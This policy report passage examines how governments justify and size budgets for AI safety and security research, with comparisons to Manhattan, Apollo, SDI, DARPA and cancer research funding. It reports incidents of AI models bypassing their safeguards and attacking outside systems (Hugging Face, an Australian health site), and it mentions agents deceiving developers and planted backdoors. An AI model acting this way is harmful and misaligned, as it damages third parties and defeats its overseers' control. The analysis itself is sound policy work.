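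The additionality test partly addresses this problem. Companies can charge for work that makes a model more useful, so public funders should give it low priority. Protecting weights from theft or detecting collusion among agents does much less to make a model more capable. Interpretability is harder to classify, because a researcher who understands a model better may also find ways to improve it. Officials who justify spending on the grounds that it speeds up adoption can't fully rely on this argument, since they want companies and public services to use more AI.

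### National security

Officials can most easily justify a large sum on security grounds, because governments already accept that they should fund defence. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and gives this as a reason why the armed forces find advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF, but does not set a budget for it.

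Members of Congress usually stress the danger from attackers. At a June 2026 hearing, the chair, Andy Ogles, said that skilled researchers had until recently needed months to find a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, and that frontier models were shortening that time dramatically. He argued that the federal government "cannot be the last to understand what they can do" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

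This reasoning supports testing by government staff who know how weapons and cyberattacks work and can see intelligence about who might use them. Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would require the National Security Agency to review the most powerful models within 30 days, with one possible extension. If Congress passed it, the number of new models and the deadline would largely determine how many testers the government needed. Research into why models behave as they do would still need a separate budget.

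In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) uses national security to justify a far larger budget. He puts world spending on alignment, public and private, below $400 million a year. He calculates that if eleven countries with AI safety institutes each added 1% of their public research spending, the total would rise almost tenfold, which implies a fund of a little under $4 billion a year. The 1% is a share governments might be willing to give, and Fox does not derive it from the size of the threat. He expects the security argument to appeal to both political parties because nobody wants cyberattacks on power grids or engineered pandemics.

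However, security money can easily go to other purposes. *CYBERCOM Seeks Funding Increase for AI-Driven Operations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that US Cyber Command asked for $138 million for its AI programme in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before. That is about five times the total requested for CAISI, and it is mainly for using AI in cyber operations, with AI assurance as one item among many. Classification is also a problem, because secret research loses much of the spillover that justified public funding if other developers cannot read the results.

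### How "safety" became "security"

In 2023 governments talked mostly about safety. The title of President Biden's October executive order called for the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. In November Britain, the United States, China and more than twenty other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute.

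Both governments changed their language in 2025. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January and issued one titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". On 14 February, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and stated that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The US institute became CAISI in June, dropping "safety" from its name.

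It is less clear how much the work itself changed. Kyle said it wouldn't change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But the same announcement included a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). The AI Security Institute has since moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which would also have suited its old name.

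The two governments also disagree about what belongs under the new heading. British ministers told AISI not to work on freedom of speech. The White House asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. The fiscal 2027 request then tied $5 million of CAISI's increase to "free speech and American values".

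Applicants who study how to keep control of AI agents can describe their work as safety, security or reliability without changing their experiments. Those who study discrimination by AI systems cannot do the same, because both governments have removed the reason their specialised institutes might have funded that research.

### Trust as a condition of growth

Ministers who want economic growth tend to argue that people and companies will use AI more if they can rely on it. The British Budget of October 2026, as quoted by Professional Security, stated that AI's opportunities "can only be realised if it is trusted and secure". In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told members that none of the prosperity the government hoped for was possible unless it could mitigate AI's risks. The White House blamed slow adoption in large organisations partly on "distrust or lack of understanding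 of the technology". Kraprayoon cites polling in which only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI.

Programmes justified this way would focus on tests and standards that buyers can use. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system, for example, needs to know how often the system makes mistakes on patients like those the hospital treats. The White House proposed efforts in health care, energy and agriculture to develop national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity.

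The possible gains from wider use of AI are so large that almost any budget looks cheap. If wider use added $10 billion a year to the economy, each day of that gain would be worth about $27 million, so CAISI's requested budget would pay for itself by bringing adoption forward one day. The same calculation would justify a budget ten times as large if it brought adoption forward ten days. The calculation is useless until someone shows that public testing speeds adoption at all, which officials assume in the statements above.

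Companies also capture much of the gain from adoption through higher AI sales, which weakens the case for using taxes. The remaining argument for public funding is that buyers often can't judge quality. Trout argues that businesses struggle to assess complicated systems that change quickly and whose training data they can't inspect. He adds that private insurers and AI vendors have begun to cover small and medium losses, which gives customers some protection and a sign of quality. Public testing therefore seems most useful where a failure would be too large or unusual for insurers and vendors to cover. A government also needs to raise reliability and not just confidence, since people who trust a bad system more will be worse off.

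### Competition and influence over standards

The White House opened its 2025 plan by claiming that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". A country that helps write technical standards can make them fit its own companies' products, and foreign customers may prefer systems that a respected laboratory has tested. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* cites the global adoption of American AI and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" as reasons for CAISI's budget increase. The agency's budget and policy directors repeated the wording to their advisory committee in June (slides in Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

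Supporters outside government use similar language. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including safety groups, universities and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators for more money for NIST. They began with maintaining America's edge, and also mentioned protecting the public from harm. This wording is sensible lobbying, although it could bring in money for work the safety groups don't particularly want.

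International competition is a reason to fund standards staff, travel to international meetings, and tests that compare American and foreign models, none of which need be expensive. The NIST request would add 34 posts and raise the number of published reports on frontier models from four to eight in fiscal 2027, and from five to twelve by 2029. Matching a rival's spending could cost far more, and it would be a weak basis for a budget even if China's spending were known.

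Critics worry that public money makes research political, and several events at CAISI in 2026 support that concern. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility towards Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department took down a page about testing agreements with three companies. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. NIST based its request on a target for published reports, which CAISI cannot meet if the ban lasts.

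In its fiscal 2027 request, the White House used political arguments to justify cuts as well as increases. Concern for free speech helped CAISI gain $5 million. But MeriTalk reported that the White House also proposed cutting $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks and infrastructure, and accused it of paying more attention to censorship than to critical systems. Government Executive (2026) linked several other proposed cuts to the administration's campaign against "wokeness", including in AI systems used by the government.

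Private funding would not remove the problem, because companies and donors have their own interests. Governments can reduce it by dividing money among several agencies, letting outside scientists decide which projects get grants, and requiring publication unless a result would help an attacker. A director with a fixed term would be harder to dismiss after four days. These protections work better for university research than for testing, where the government needs access to secrets and must be able to act on what it finds. They also undercut Fox's hope that a focus on security would keep the subject out of party politics.

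### Preventing a catastrophe

Officials seldom ask for money solely to prevent a disaster on the scale of a pandemic or worse. They usually mention that risk as part of an argument about security. In a written statement explaining AISI's new name (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He wrote that nobody yet knew how large these risks were, but that the government could not ignore them.

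This is the only one of the five reasons that clearly supports research on systems more powerful than any that exist. It would justify funding work on keeping control of AI agents that deceive their developers, or on designs with mathematical safety guarantees, even if no current customer wanted either. It can also support the largest budgets, because a small reduction in the chance of an enormous loss can be worth billions. The amount it justifies depends heavily on probabilities that experts dispute, so the calculation needs separate treatment.

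One alternative to public spending is to make AI companies liable for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Liability works poorly for the worst cases because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company with $50 billion in assets that causes $500 billion of damage is what lawyers call judgment-proof, and it bears at most a tenth of the loss. It therefore has too little incentive to spend on safety, and compensation may be of little use to anyone after a large enough disaster.

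Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic losses, ideally through a single specialised insurer that AI developers own together. The insurer would lose money from any member's accident, so it would have reason to inspect every member and pay for research they could all share. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they created an institute to inspect plants and share good practice. Their mutual insurer requires membership of the institute and uses its inspections when setting premiums.

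The precedent is encouraging, but the operators already had insurance when the accident happened, and Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, gives federal regulators part of the credit for later improvements. Legislators would first have to pass the mandate, and insurers would need a way to price a disaster that has never occurred. Trout doubts that insurers would pay for research into entirely new ways of building AI that had no bearing on their customers' products. He considers public grants essential for that research, so insurance seems more likely to supplement public funding than to replace it.

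A levy would make companies provide the money, but public bodies would still choose the research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones, whose model of how much to spend is a type of expected-loss calculation, has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should pay for safety research. A 0.1% tax on $100 billion of annual chip sales would raise $100 million a year. Congress would still have to appropriate the proceeds unless the law dedicated them to research, and companies would probably pass some of the cost to their customers. A levy addresses the complaint that taxpayers are subsidising rich companies, but it doesn't show how much research is worth funding.

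Governments could instead order companies to put more of their own computing into safety. Gan models a laboratory that gives 5% of its computing to safety research, 50% to making models more capable and 45% to customers. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%. Moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. Gan assumes both the starting probability and the effect of safety research, so the result shows only that a mandate could matter a great deal if such research works. Inspectors would also have to distinguish safety work from capability work, which Gan considers difficult.

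Tax credits, another option Fox mentions, would raise the same classification problem. They would also reward companies for research they already do, so they would produce little additional research.

### The incidents of 2026 as arguments for money

Until 2026, advocates of larger budgets relied mostly on laboratory tests and forecasts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws, gave them a concrete example. In MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*, published in May, two members of Congress from different parties called for expanding CISA, which had about 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. One of them, James Walkinshaw, named Mythos as a challenge for the government. They wanted to strengthen the defences of networks such a model might help someone attack, but their proposal would not necessarily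 have funded research on the model itself.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The next day, Representative Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the centre would need close to $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more money. Kratsios said it was hard to hire experts who can earn much more in private companies.

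But Obernolte had settled on the $100 million before the attack. In June he offered an amendment to raise his own bill's $20 million a year to that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. The attack gave him a stronger reason to act quickly but no new information about the cost. It also raised the question of why taxpayers should pay for a failure at one of the world's richest AI companies. The best answer is that Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's precautions, and an outside body can look for weaknesses that a developer misses or prefers not to report.

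The Treasury announced the British package on 24 October, after further incidents. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. The PHP flaws are unlikely to have prompted the £120 million, because techUK had already asked for more AISI money and budgets take months to negotiate. The £40 million unit for rogue agents corresponds much more closely to the year's incidents.

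Frightening events can also attract money for problems they don't illustrate. In early December, a congressional staff member, Moira Bergin, cited recent failures at airlines, banks and Microsoft as evidence of "deferred investment in security", according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. The transportation secretary had blamed the grounding of flights on a badly configured router. Bergin argued that Congress had to fix such failures whatever their cause. That is a reasonable argument for network security but would be a poor one for AI research, and an official who used the grounding to justify AI research would lose credibility once someone checked the cause.

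Examples like these support a more basic objection, that governments should spend the money on resilience. Better-protected hospitals and power grids would suffer less from an attack, whether it came from a rogue model, a criminal or a foreign state, and protecting them wouldn't depend on any AI company's cooperation. Bergin suggested that politicians neglect this work because buying security licences brings them little publicity. Walkinshaw noted that local governments and infrastructure operators often can't afford to defend themselves.

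The objection is a good one, but the research budgets are so small that redirecting them would add little to defence. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027, roughly a hundred times the $27 million requested for CAISI, so giving CISA all of CAISI's money would increase its budget by about 1%. Britain's October package put £295 million into biosecurity and cyber defence, well over twice the new money for AISI. Resilience also has limits. A hospital can patch its software against a known flaw, but it can't make a diagnostic model reliable or find out whether an agent is concealing its actions. Defenders need research and testing to learn which attacks new models make possible, so a small research budget may make the larger defence budget more effective, though how much more is uncertain. If the research budget grew to several hundred million dollars a year,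 its supporters would have to show that the next $10 million would do more good there than if it were spent on a hospital's network.

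## How defence and space programmes were justified and sized

People who want far more money for AI trustworthiness and security research often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Both show that a government can find enormous sums for a technical goal within a few years. Missile defence has also had presidential support, but its record since 1983 is much less encouraging.

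### The Manhattan Project

In 1939 scientists who feared that Germany might build an atomic weapon urged the US government to speed up its own research. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and final approval that December. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the Manhattan Project had cost $2.2 billion, nearly fifteen times as much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

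The planners made their estimate before anyone had produced enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb. They couldn't tell which fuel would be easier to make, so the Army built plants for both, at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Those plants accounted for most of the cost, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for only about 4% of spending up to the end of 1945. Comparing an AI research budget with the cost of the whole Manhattan Project therefore mostly means comparing research with heavy industry.

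Hardly anyone in Congress examined spending on the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to fund the project with effectively no limit, though they knew almost nothing about it. This was possible because the public already supported spending on the war. In its peak year, the project accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP.

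The project's success was easy to recognise because a test bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, which removed the original reason for the project, but the work continued.

### Apollo

The Soviet Union put the first human in space in April 1961. President Kennedy then asked his advisers for a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". NASA had been studying a lunar landing since 1959, so it could answer quickly. In May, Kennedy told Congress that the new course would cost $531 million in fiscal 1962 and another $7 billion to $9 billion over five years. NASA's early estimate for the whole effort was about $20 billion, a figure its administrator, James Webb, had raised to leave room for later cuts.

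Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. That is about 29% above the early estimate, a much smaller overrun than the Manhattan Project's, and the advance studies and Webb's padding probably helped limit it. The true overrun may be even smaller, because cost totals for Apollo differ in what they include. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, used NASA's budget submissions and found $20.6 billion of direct costs for rockets, spacecraft and operations. Launch sites, tracking stations and civil servants' salaries added $5.2 billion. The Congressional Research Service used a lower total of $19.4 billion, from a table that Dreier warns against because it omits all indirect costs and mixes proposed spending with actual contracts.

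The choice of price index matters even more. The Planetary Society puts Apollo's cost at $309 billion in 2025 dollars, using an index NASA designed for aerospace projects. With the price index for the whole economy, the same $25.8 billion comes to roughly $190 billion.

Published shares of GDP differ as well. The Congressional Research Service gives 0.4% for Apollo's peak year. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives about 0.8%, but it counts all of NASA's spending, including satellites, planetary probes and aeronautics. In fiscal 1966, Apollo cost about $3.0 billion and NASA as a whole spent about $5.9 billion, when GDP was roughly $780 billion. Averaging over the fourteen years lowers both shares by about half.

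| What the share covers | Share of GDP | Same share of a $30 trillion economy, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, average for 1960 to 1973 | 0.2% | $60 billion |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $120 billion |
| All of NASA, average for 1960 to 1973 | 0.4% | $120 billion |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.8% | $240 billion |

An "Apollo-sized effort" could therefore mean anything from $60 billion to $240 billion a year. The 0.4% figure alone is ambiguous, because it fits both Apollo's peak and NASA's average.

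Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The Planetary Society argues that this early money helped the programme succeed by letting engineers work on the hardest problems first, and that most later NASA programmes missed their schedules because they lacked it. Artemis, the current programme to return to the Moon, will have cost roughly $105 billion by its first landing, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars, according to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026).

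Apollo officially had five goals, including scientific exploration and American preeminence in space, but people judged it by whether it landed astronauts on the Moon. After six landings, NASA stated in its budget proposal that the programme had met its objectives and needed no money for fiscal 1974.

### Missile defence from Reagan to Golden Dome

In March 1983 President Reagan called for defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A panel under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, drew up a research plan meant to let a later president decide, in the early 1990s, whether to build a system. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) that followed had a first budget plan of nearly $26 billion over six years, according to the CBO's *Analysis of the Costs of the Administration's Strategic Defense Initiative 1985-1989* (1984). (The CBO, or Congressional Budget Office, estimates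 costs for Congress.)

Much of the money for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was not new. In fiscal 1984, $941 million of its $991 million came from programmes that existed before Reagan's speech. The Pentagon had already planned to spend about $15 billion on the same kind of research from 1985 to 1989. The SDI plan came to about $24 billion, a figure based partly on press reports for the later years, so the increase was about $9 billion, less than two-fifths of the total. CBO analysts also questioned how the programme was defined, because Reagan had spoken of nuclear weapons in general but the plan left out defence against bombers and cruise missiles.

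Congress never gave SDI what the Pentagon asked for. Appropriations from 1985 to 1993 averaged 29% below the requests, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. For fiscal 1987 the administration asked for $5.35 billion and got $3.5 billion, which Physics Today described as well below what Fletcher's panel had judged necessary. Managers still kept planning as if they would get the full amount. They cancelled Starlab, a target-tracking and weapon-pointing experiment, after spending $600 million on it, and cut back a large laser project after building a $72.4 million facility for it.

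Cost estimates for the first system SDI might deploy were no steadier, falling from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in November 1989. Officials had redesigned the parts, planned to buy fewer of them, reduced support costs and changed their cost models. Some of the reductions were real savings, but an estimate that drops 62% in under two and a half years is a poor basis for a decision.

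By the end of fiscal 1993 SDI had cost $30.4 billion. Its aim had shrunk from stopping a massive Soviet attack to stopping a limited one, and then to protecting troops and allies overseas. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Enters Second Decade With No Hardware, $30-Billion Tab* (1993) reported that no new missile defence weapon was in service at the programme's tenth anniversary. Supporters can reply that SDI was a research programme and that it put pressure on Soviet arms negotiators. The Reagan White House made the second claim at the time, but it is very hard to test.

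President Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome, his plan for a missile shield over the whole country, would cost $175 billion, but very little detail was public. A year later, CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system matching the President's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars. Weapons in orbit account for about 70% of the acquisition cost. Without them the total would fall to $448 billion, as Defense One (2026) reported, but the order asked for them. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, objected that outside estimates simply multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). CBO had too little information about the Pentagon's design to estimate its cost directly.

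Even at $1.2 trillion, the system "would not be an impenetrable shield", according to the CBO, and Russia or China might overwhelm it (quoted in *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Officials therefore have no clear test of success unless they settle for stopping smaller attacks.

Congress provided about $23 billion for Golden Dome in 2025 through reconciliation, an unusual route for such funding that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $17.5 billion, of which less than $400 million was in the regular defence budget, according to Defense One's *Trump's $18B Golden Dome request bets almost entirely on reconciliation* (2026). Senior Senate Republicans doubted that another reconciliation bill would pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would put $9.4 billion into the regular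 budget instead, as MeriTalk reported, while the House bill includes only the $398 million the President requested there. The two amounts differ by a factor of more than twenty, mainly because the committees disagree about which law should fund the programme.

As with SDI, part of the Golden Dome budget may be funding for existing programmes under a new name. Bloomberg Government's *Golden Dome Funds Hide in Fiscal 2026 Missile Defense Line Items* (2026) found dozens of new and older missile defence items, worth about $36 billion, that seldom mentioned Golden Dome, and suggested that the Pentagon was using the name as a catch-all.

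The table puts the programmes on one footing, using the price index for the whole economy. The conversions are approximate.

| Programme | Total in money of the time | Total in 2025 dollars | Average per year in 2025 dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | $32 billion | $6 billion | 0.4% at peak |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $25.8 billion | $190 billion | $14 billion | 0.4% at peak |
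| SDI, 1985–93 | $30.4 billion | $65 billion | $7 billion | About 0.07% in 1987 |
| Golden Dome, CBO estimate for 20 years | Not applicable | $1.2 trillion | $60 billion | About 0.2% on average |

Adjusted for inflation, SDI cost slightly more per year than the Manhattan Project, and it delivered no weapon in nine years. The amount spent on a programme is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will work.

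### How DARPA sizes a programme

The Pentagon set up DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik, to avoid being surprised by a rival's technology again. The agency has recently had about $4 billion a year, divided among a couple of hundred programmes that usually last three to five years. A programme manager, who also stays only a few years, proposes each one. The manager has to answer a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s: what the manager is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new, who would care, what it will cost, how long it will take, and which tests will show progress halfway and at the end.

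The programme manager can work out the budget from the answers. Suppose a programme starts with six research teams at $2 million a year each for eighteen months. The three best continue for two more years at $4 million a year each. An independent group tests the teams' work throughout and costs $2 million a year. The total is $49 million over three and a half years, or $14 million a year. If every team fails the midterm test at eighteen months, the manager can stop the programme after spending $21 million.

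DARPA's method suits much AI trustworthiness research, because a funder can try several methods of detecting hidden behaviour in models, for example, and drop the ones that fail. It suits slower work less well, because a five-year limit discourages researchers from building tools that others will need for decades, and somebody else has to pay to maintain whatever a programme produces. The method also doesn't settle how much DARPA should have in total. That is decided in the yearly bargaining over the defence budget, and managers compete for shares of the total.

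### Cybersecurity research

Cybersecurity research is the closest in content to research on AI trustworthiness and security. In both fields, private companies own most of the systems, attackers change their methods, and customers can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one. Cybersecurity research budgets have been tiny compared with Apollo's.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Cyber Security Research and Development Act of 2002, which authorized about $900 million over five years for NSF and NIST, or $180 million a year. In 2005 a committee of presidential advisers called for another $90 million a year for NSF's civilian research, citing, among other evidence, that NSF had funded only about 8% of the applications to its main cybersecurity programme in 2004. Counting good proposals that go unfunded is a better way to size a research budget than copying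 another programme's share of GDP, because it shows that people are ready to do the work. But the count can mislead, since researchers write more proposals when they expect money, and a young field may have few applicants however important it is.

Spending has grown gradually since then, without a crash programme. Even if all federal agencies together spent $1 billion a year on such research, roughly four times DARPA's 2025 budget for it, that would be about 0.003% of GDP.

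No event could mark the end of this work as the Moon landing did for Apollo, so officials have to measure particular results. One example is the Advanced Encryption Standard, a method of scrambling data that NIST selected through an open international competition and published in 2001. A 2018 study commissioned by NIST estimated that the standard had brought the American economy about $250 billion in benefits over two decades. That figure depends on what companies would have used otherwise, which nobody can observe, but even a hundredth of it would far exceed what NIST spent. The competition worked partly because outsiders could take years trying to break a fixed design, but AI models change too often for that.

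### Does defence research displace private research?

Public funding could replace money that companies would have spent anyway, or push up researchers' pay without producing more research. The best evidence on defence comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025), which uses data on industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and on individual firms in France.

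Directly comparing government and company research spending would mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing, or ones in trouble. The economists therefore predicted each industry's defence research funding from changes in its country's total defence research spending, which depend mainly on wars and politics. They then measured how private research spending responded to the predicted changes. On average, a 10% rise in government-funded research in an industry led companies to raise their own research spending by roughly 5%. Companies hired more researchers, so higher pay does not explain the whole increase. Productivity also rose.

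Suppose a government pays for $100 million of research in an industry and companies pay for $200 million. Another $10 million of public money, a 10% increase, would bring in about $10 million of private money, a 5% increase. This estimate is good evidence against the claim that defence research usually crowds out private research, but applying the same percentages to AI would be a mistake. Where companies spend $10 billion and the government spends $100 million, they imply that $10 million of public money would attract $500 million from companies, which is implausible. Experienced AI researchers are also scarce and expensive, so a sudden increase in funding might raise their pay more than the averages suggest.

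### Which defence arguments apply to AI

Governments justified nearly all of these programmes partly by naming an adversary. The same argument applies almost unchanged to research on protecting model weights from theft. But a diagnostic system can misread a scan without any adversary being involved, and the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was an American company's own product. A budget that depends on an adversary may also shrink when the threat does. The United States scaled back its goals for SDI when the Soviet Union broke up, and an AI research budget justified by rivalry with China could likewise be cut if relations improved, even though models would still fail in unexpected ways.

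The US government was the only buyer of the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither needed other customers. Research on making AI reliable mostly depends on companies choosing to use its results. In this respect it resembles the energy research that the Congressional Research Service compares with the two projects. Federal energy research cost $118 billion from 1974 to 2008, in 2008 dollars, more than the Service's total for Apollo. It had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, much of the funding ended, including that of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress had created to back projects too risky for industry. AI bought for the armed forces is an exception, because the Pentagon is the buyer and can require a test in the contract.

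AI trustworthiness also lacks a final test like a landing on the Moon. A model can pass every existing test and fail at something nobody thought to check. Missile defence has a similar problem with decoys, since an enemy can design new ones after seeing the defence. A funder could instead set a narrower end point, such as a method that finds 95% of deliberately planted backdoors, with few false alarms, in models the method's developers have never seen. A programme could also aim to inform a decision by a fixed date, such as whether the military should let AI agents run parts of its networks. SDI took this approach at first, but its managers scheduled their decision for 1993, before they would have tested the parts together. An AI programme would need to schedule its tests before the decision.

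Some secrecy is unavoidable when researchers study how a model could help someone attack a power grid, but it can leave legislators unable to judge a programme's spending. Appropriators wrote in January 2026 that they had too little budget information to assess Golden Dome's plans for the year, according to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome got $23 billion* (2026). A new research programme that disclosed so little would struggle to keep its funding without the kind of wartime consensus that the Manhattan Project had. Publishing the budget would let legislators check the spending, even if the details of attacks stayed classified.

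The biggest difference is probably that the government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and everything they made, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and most of the computers that run them. Berg and Ho calculate that a national AI project would get $122 billion to $244 billion a year if it received the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or all of NASA did at their peaks, but that money would buy chips to train a much larger model. Safety researchers need far less because they can study models that companies have already paid to build. Proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" that use those shares of GDP therefore include the cost of factories that safety research does not need. Researchers do need permission to examine the models, including versions not yet on sale. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could order his laboratories to cooperate,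 but a modern programme has to negotiate access with the companies or get a law that requires it.

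## How health research programmes were justified and sized

Supporters of health research could point to people who were already ill, while supporters of defence programmes usually had to name an adversary. That argument has produced large and lasting budgets. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has about $47.2 billion for fiscal 2026, more than 4,000 times CAISI's budget. For fiscal 2027 the President asked for $41.4 billion, a cut of 12.3%, according to the Association of American Cancer Institutes' *Statement on Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Proposal* (2026). House appropriators did not adopt the cut. AAMC's *House Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 HHS Spending Bill* reports that their June 2026 bill offers $47.4 billion, plus $1.5 billion for a related agency that funds high-risk health research. Only some NIH totals include that agency.

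### The National Cancer Act of 1971

By 1970 Congress had been funding the National Cancer Institute (NCI), now part of NIH, for more than thirty years. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) traces the campaign for a larger programme to the philanthropist Mary Lasker, who wanted to restore growth in medical research funding after it slowed in the late 1960s. Her ally Senator Ralph Yarborough set up a panel of scientists and prominent citizens to make the case.

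The panel argued that Americans feared cancer more than any other disease and that recent discoveries had opened promising lines of research. Yarborough added that the government had spent $410 per person on defence that year and 89 cents on cancer research, which was less than Americans had spent on ballpoint pens. Such comparisons can help win support for spending, but they don't show how much money researchers could use.

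In December 1970 the panel recommended $400 million for fiscal 1972, up from about $230 million, and between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. A month later President Nixon asked for an extra $100 million and called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" (quoted on the web page *National Cancer Act of 1971*). The Act then authorized rising sums, which Congress never fully appropriated.

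| Fiscal year | Authorized, $ million | Appropriated, $ million | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 420 | 379 | 90% |
| 1973 | 530 | 492 | 93% |
| 1974 | 640 | 527 | 82% |
| 1975 | 804 | 692 | 86% |
| 1976 | 899 | 762 | 85% |
| 1977 | 1,074 | 815 | 76% |

Even so, NCI's 1977 budget was three and a half times its 1971 budget, or a little under two and a half times after adjusting for inflation.

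The panel also wanted an independent cancer agency modelled on NASA. NIH and most medical scientists opposed this, partly because nobody understood cancer well enough to plan its cure as engineers had planned a Moon landing. The compromise left NCI inside NIH but let its director submit its budget directly to the President.

Events soon supported the scientists' doubts. NCI was already running a large contract programme on viruses as a cause of cancer, partly to develop vaccines. In 1974 an outside committee concluded that too little was known about the disease to justify pursuing vaccines. It also found that scientists who held contracts were helping to judge proposals. NCI also had about 250 scientists draw up a seven-volume national plan. According to Rettig, the plan helped officials explain the programme to Congress but had little effect on how they ran it. Research on aligning AI systems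 is at a similarly early stage, so a large programme of directed contracts could run into the same problems.

Yarborough had talked of a cure by 1976. The panel claimed only that half of patients could survive five years, up from a third, if every hospital used the best existing methods. American cancer death rates have since fallen by about a third, partly because people smoke less, but the fall began only in the 1990s, some twenty years after the Act. Reviewers in 1976 who looked only at deaths would have judged the programme a failure.

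### The professional judgment budget

The Act also created an unusual way of sizing a budget. Every year NCI must give the President and Congress its estimate of how much money would bring the fastest progress against cancer, according to the National Cancer Institute's *About the Annual Plan & Professional Judgment Budget Proposal*. This estimate is separate from the President's budget request, and people often call it the bypass budget because it does not go through NIH and the health department first.

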